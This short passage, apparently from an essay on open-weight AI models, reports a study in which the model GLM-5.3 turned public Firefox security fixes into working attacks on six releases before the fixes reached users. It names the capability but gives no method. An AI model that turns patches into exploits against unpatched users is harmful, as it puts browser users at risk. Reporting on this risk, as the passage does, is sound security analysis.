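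Even a well-used head start can be too short if repairs are slow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users.
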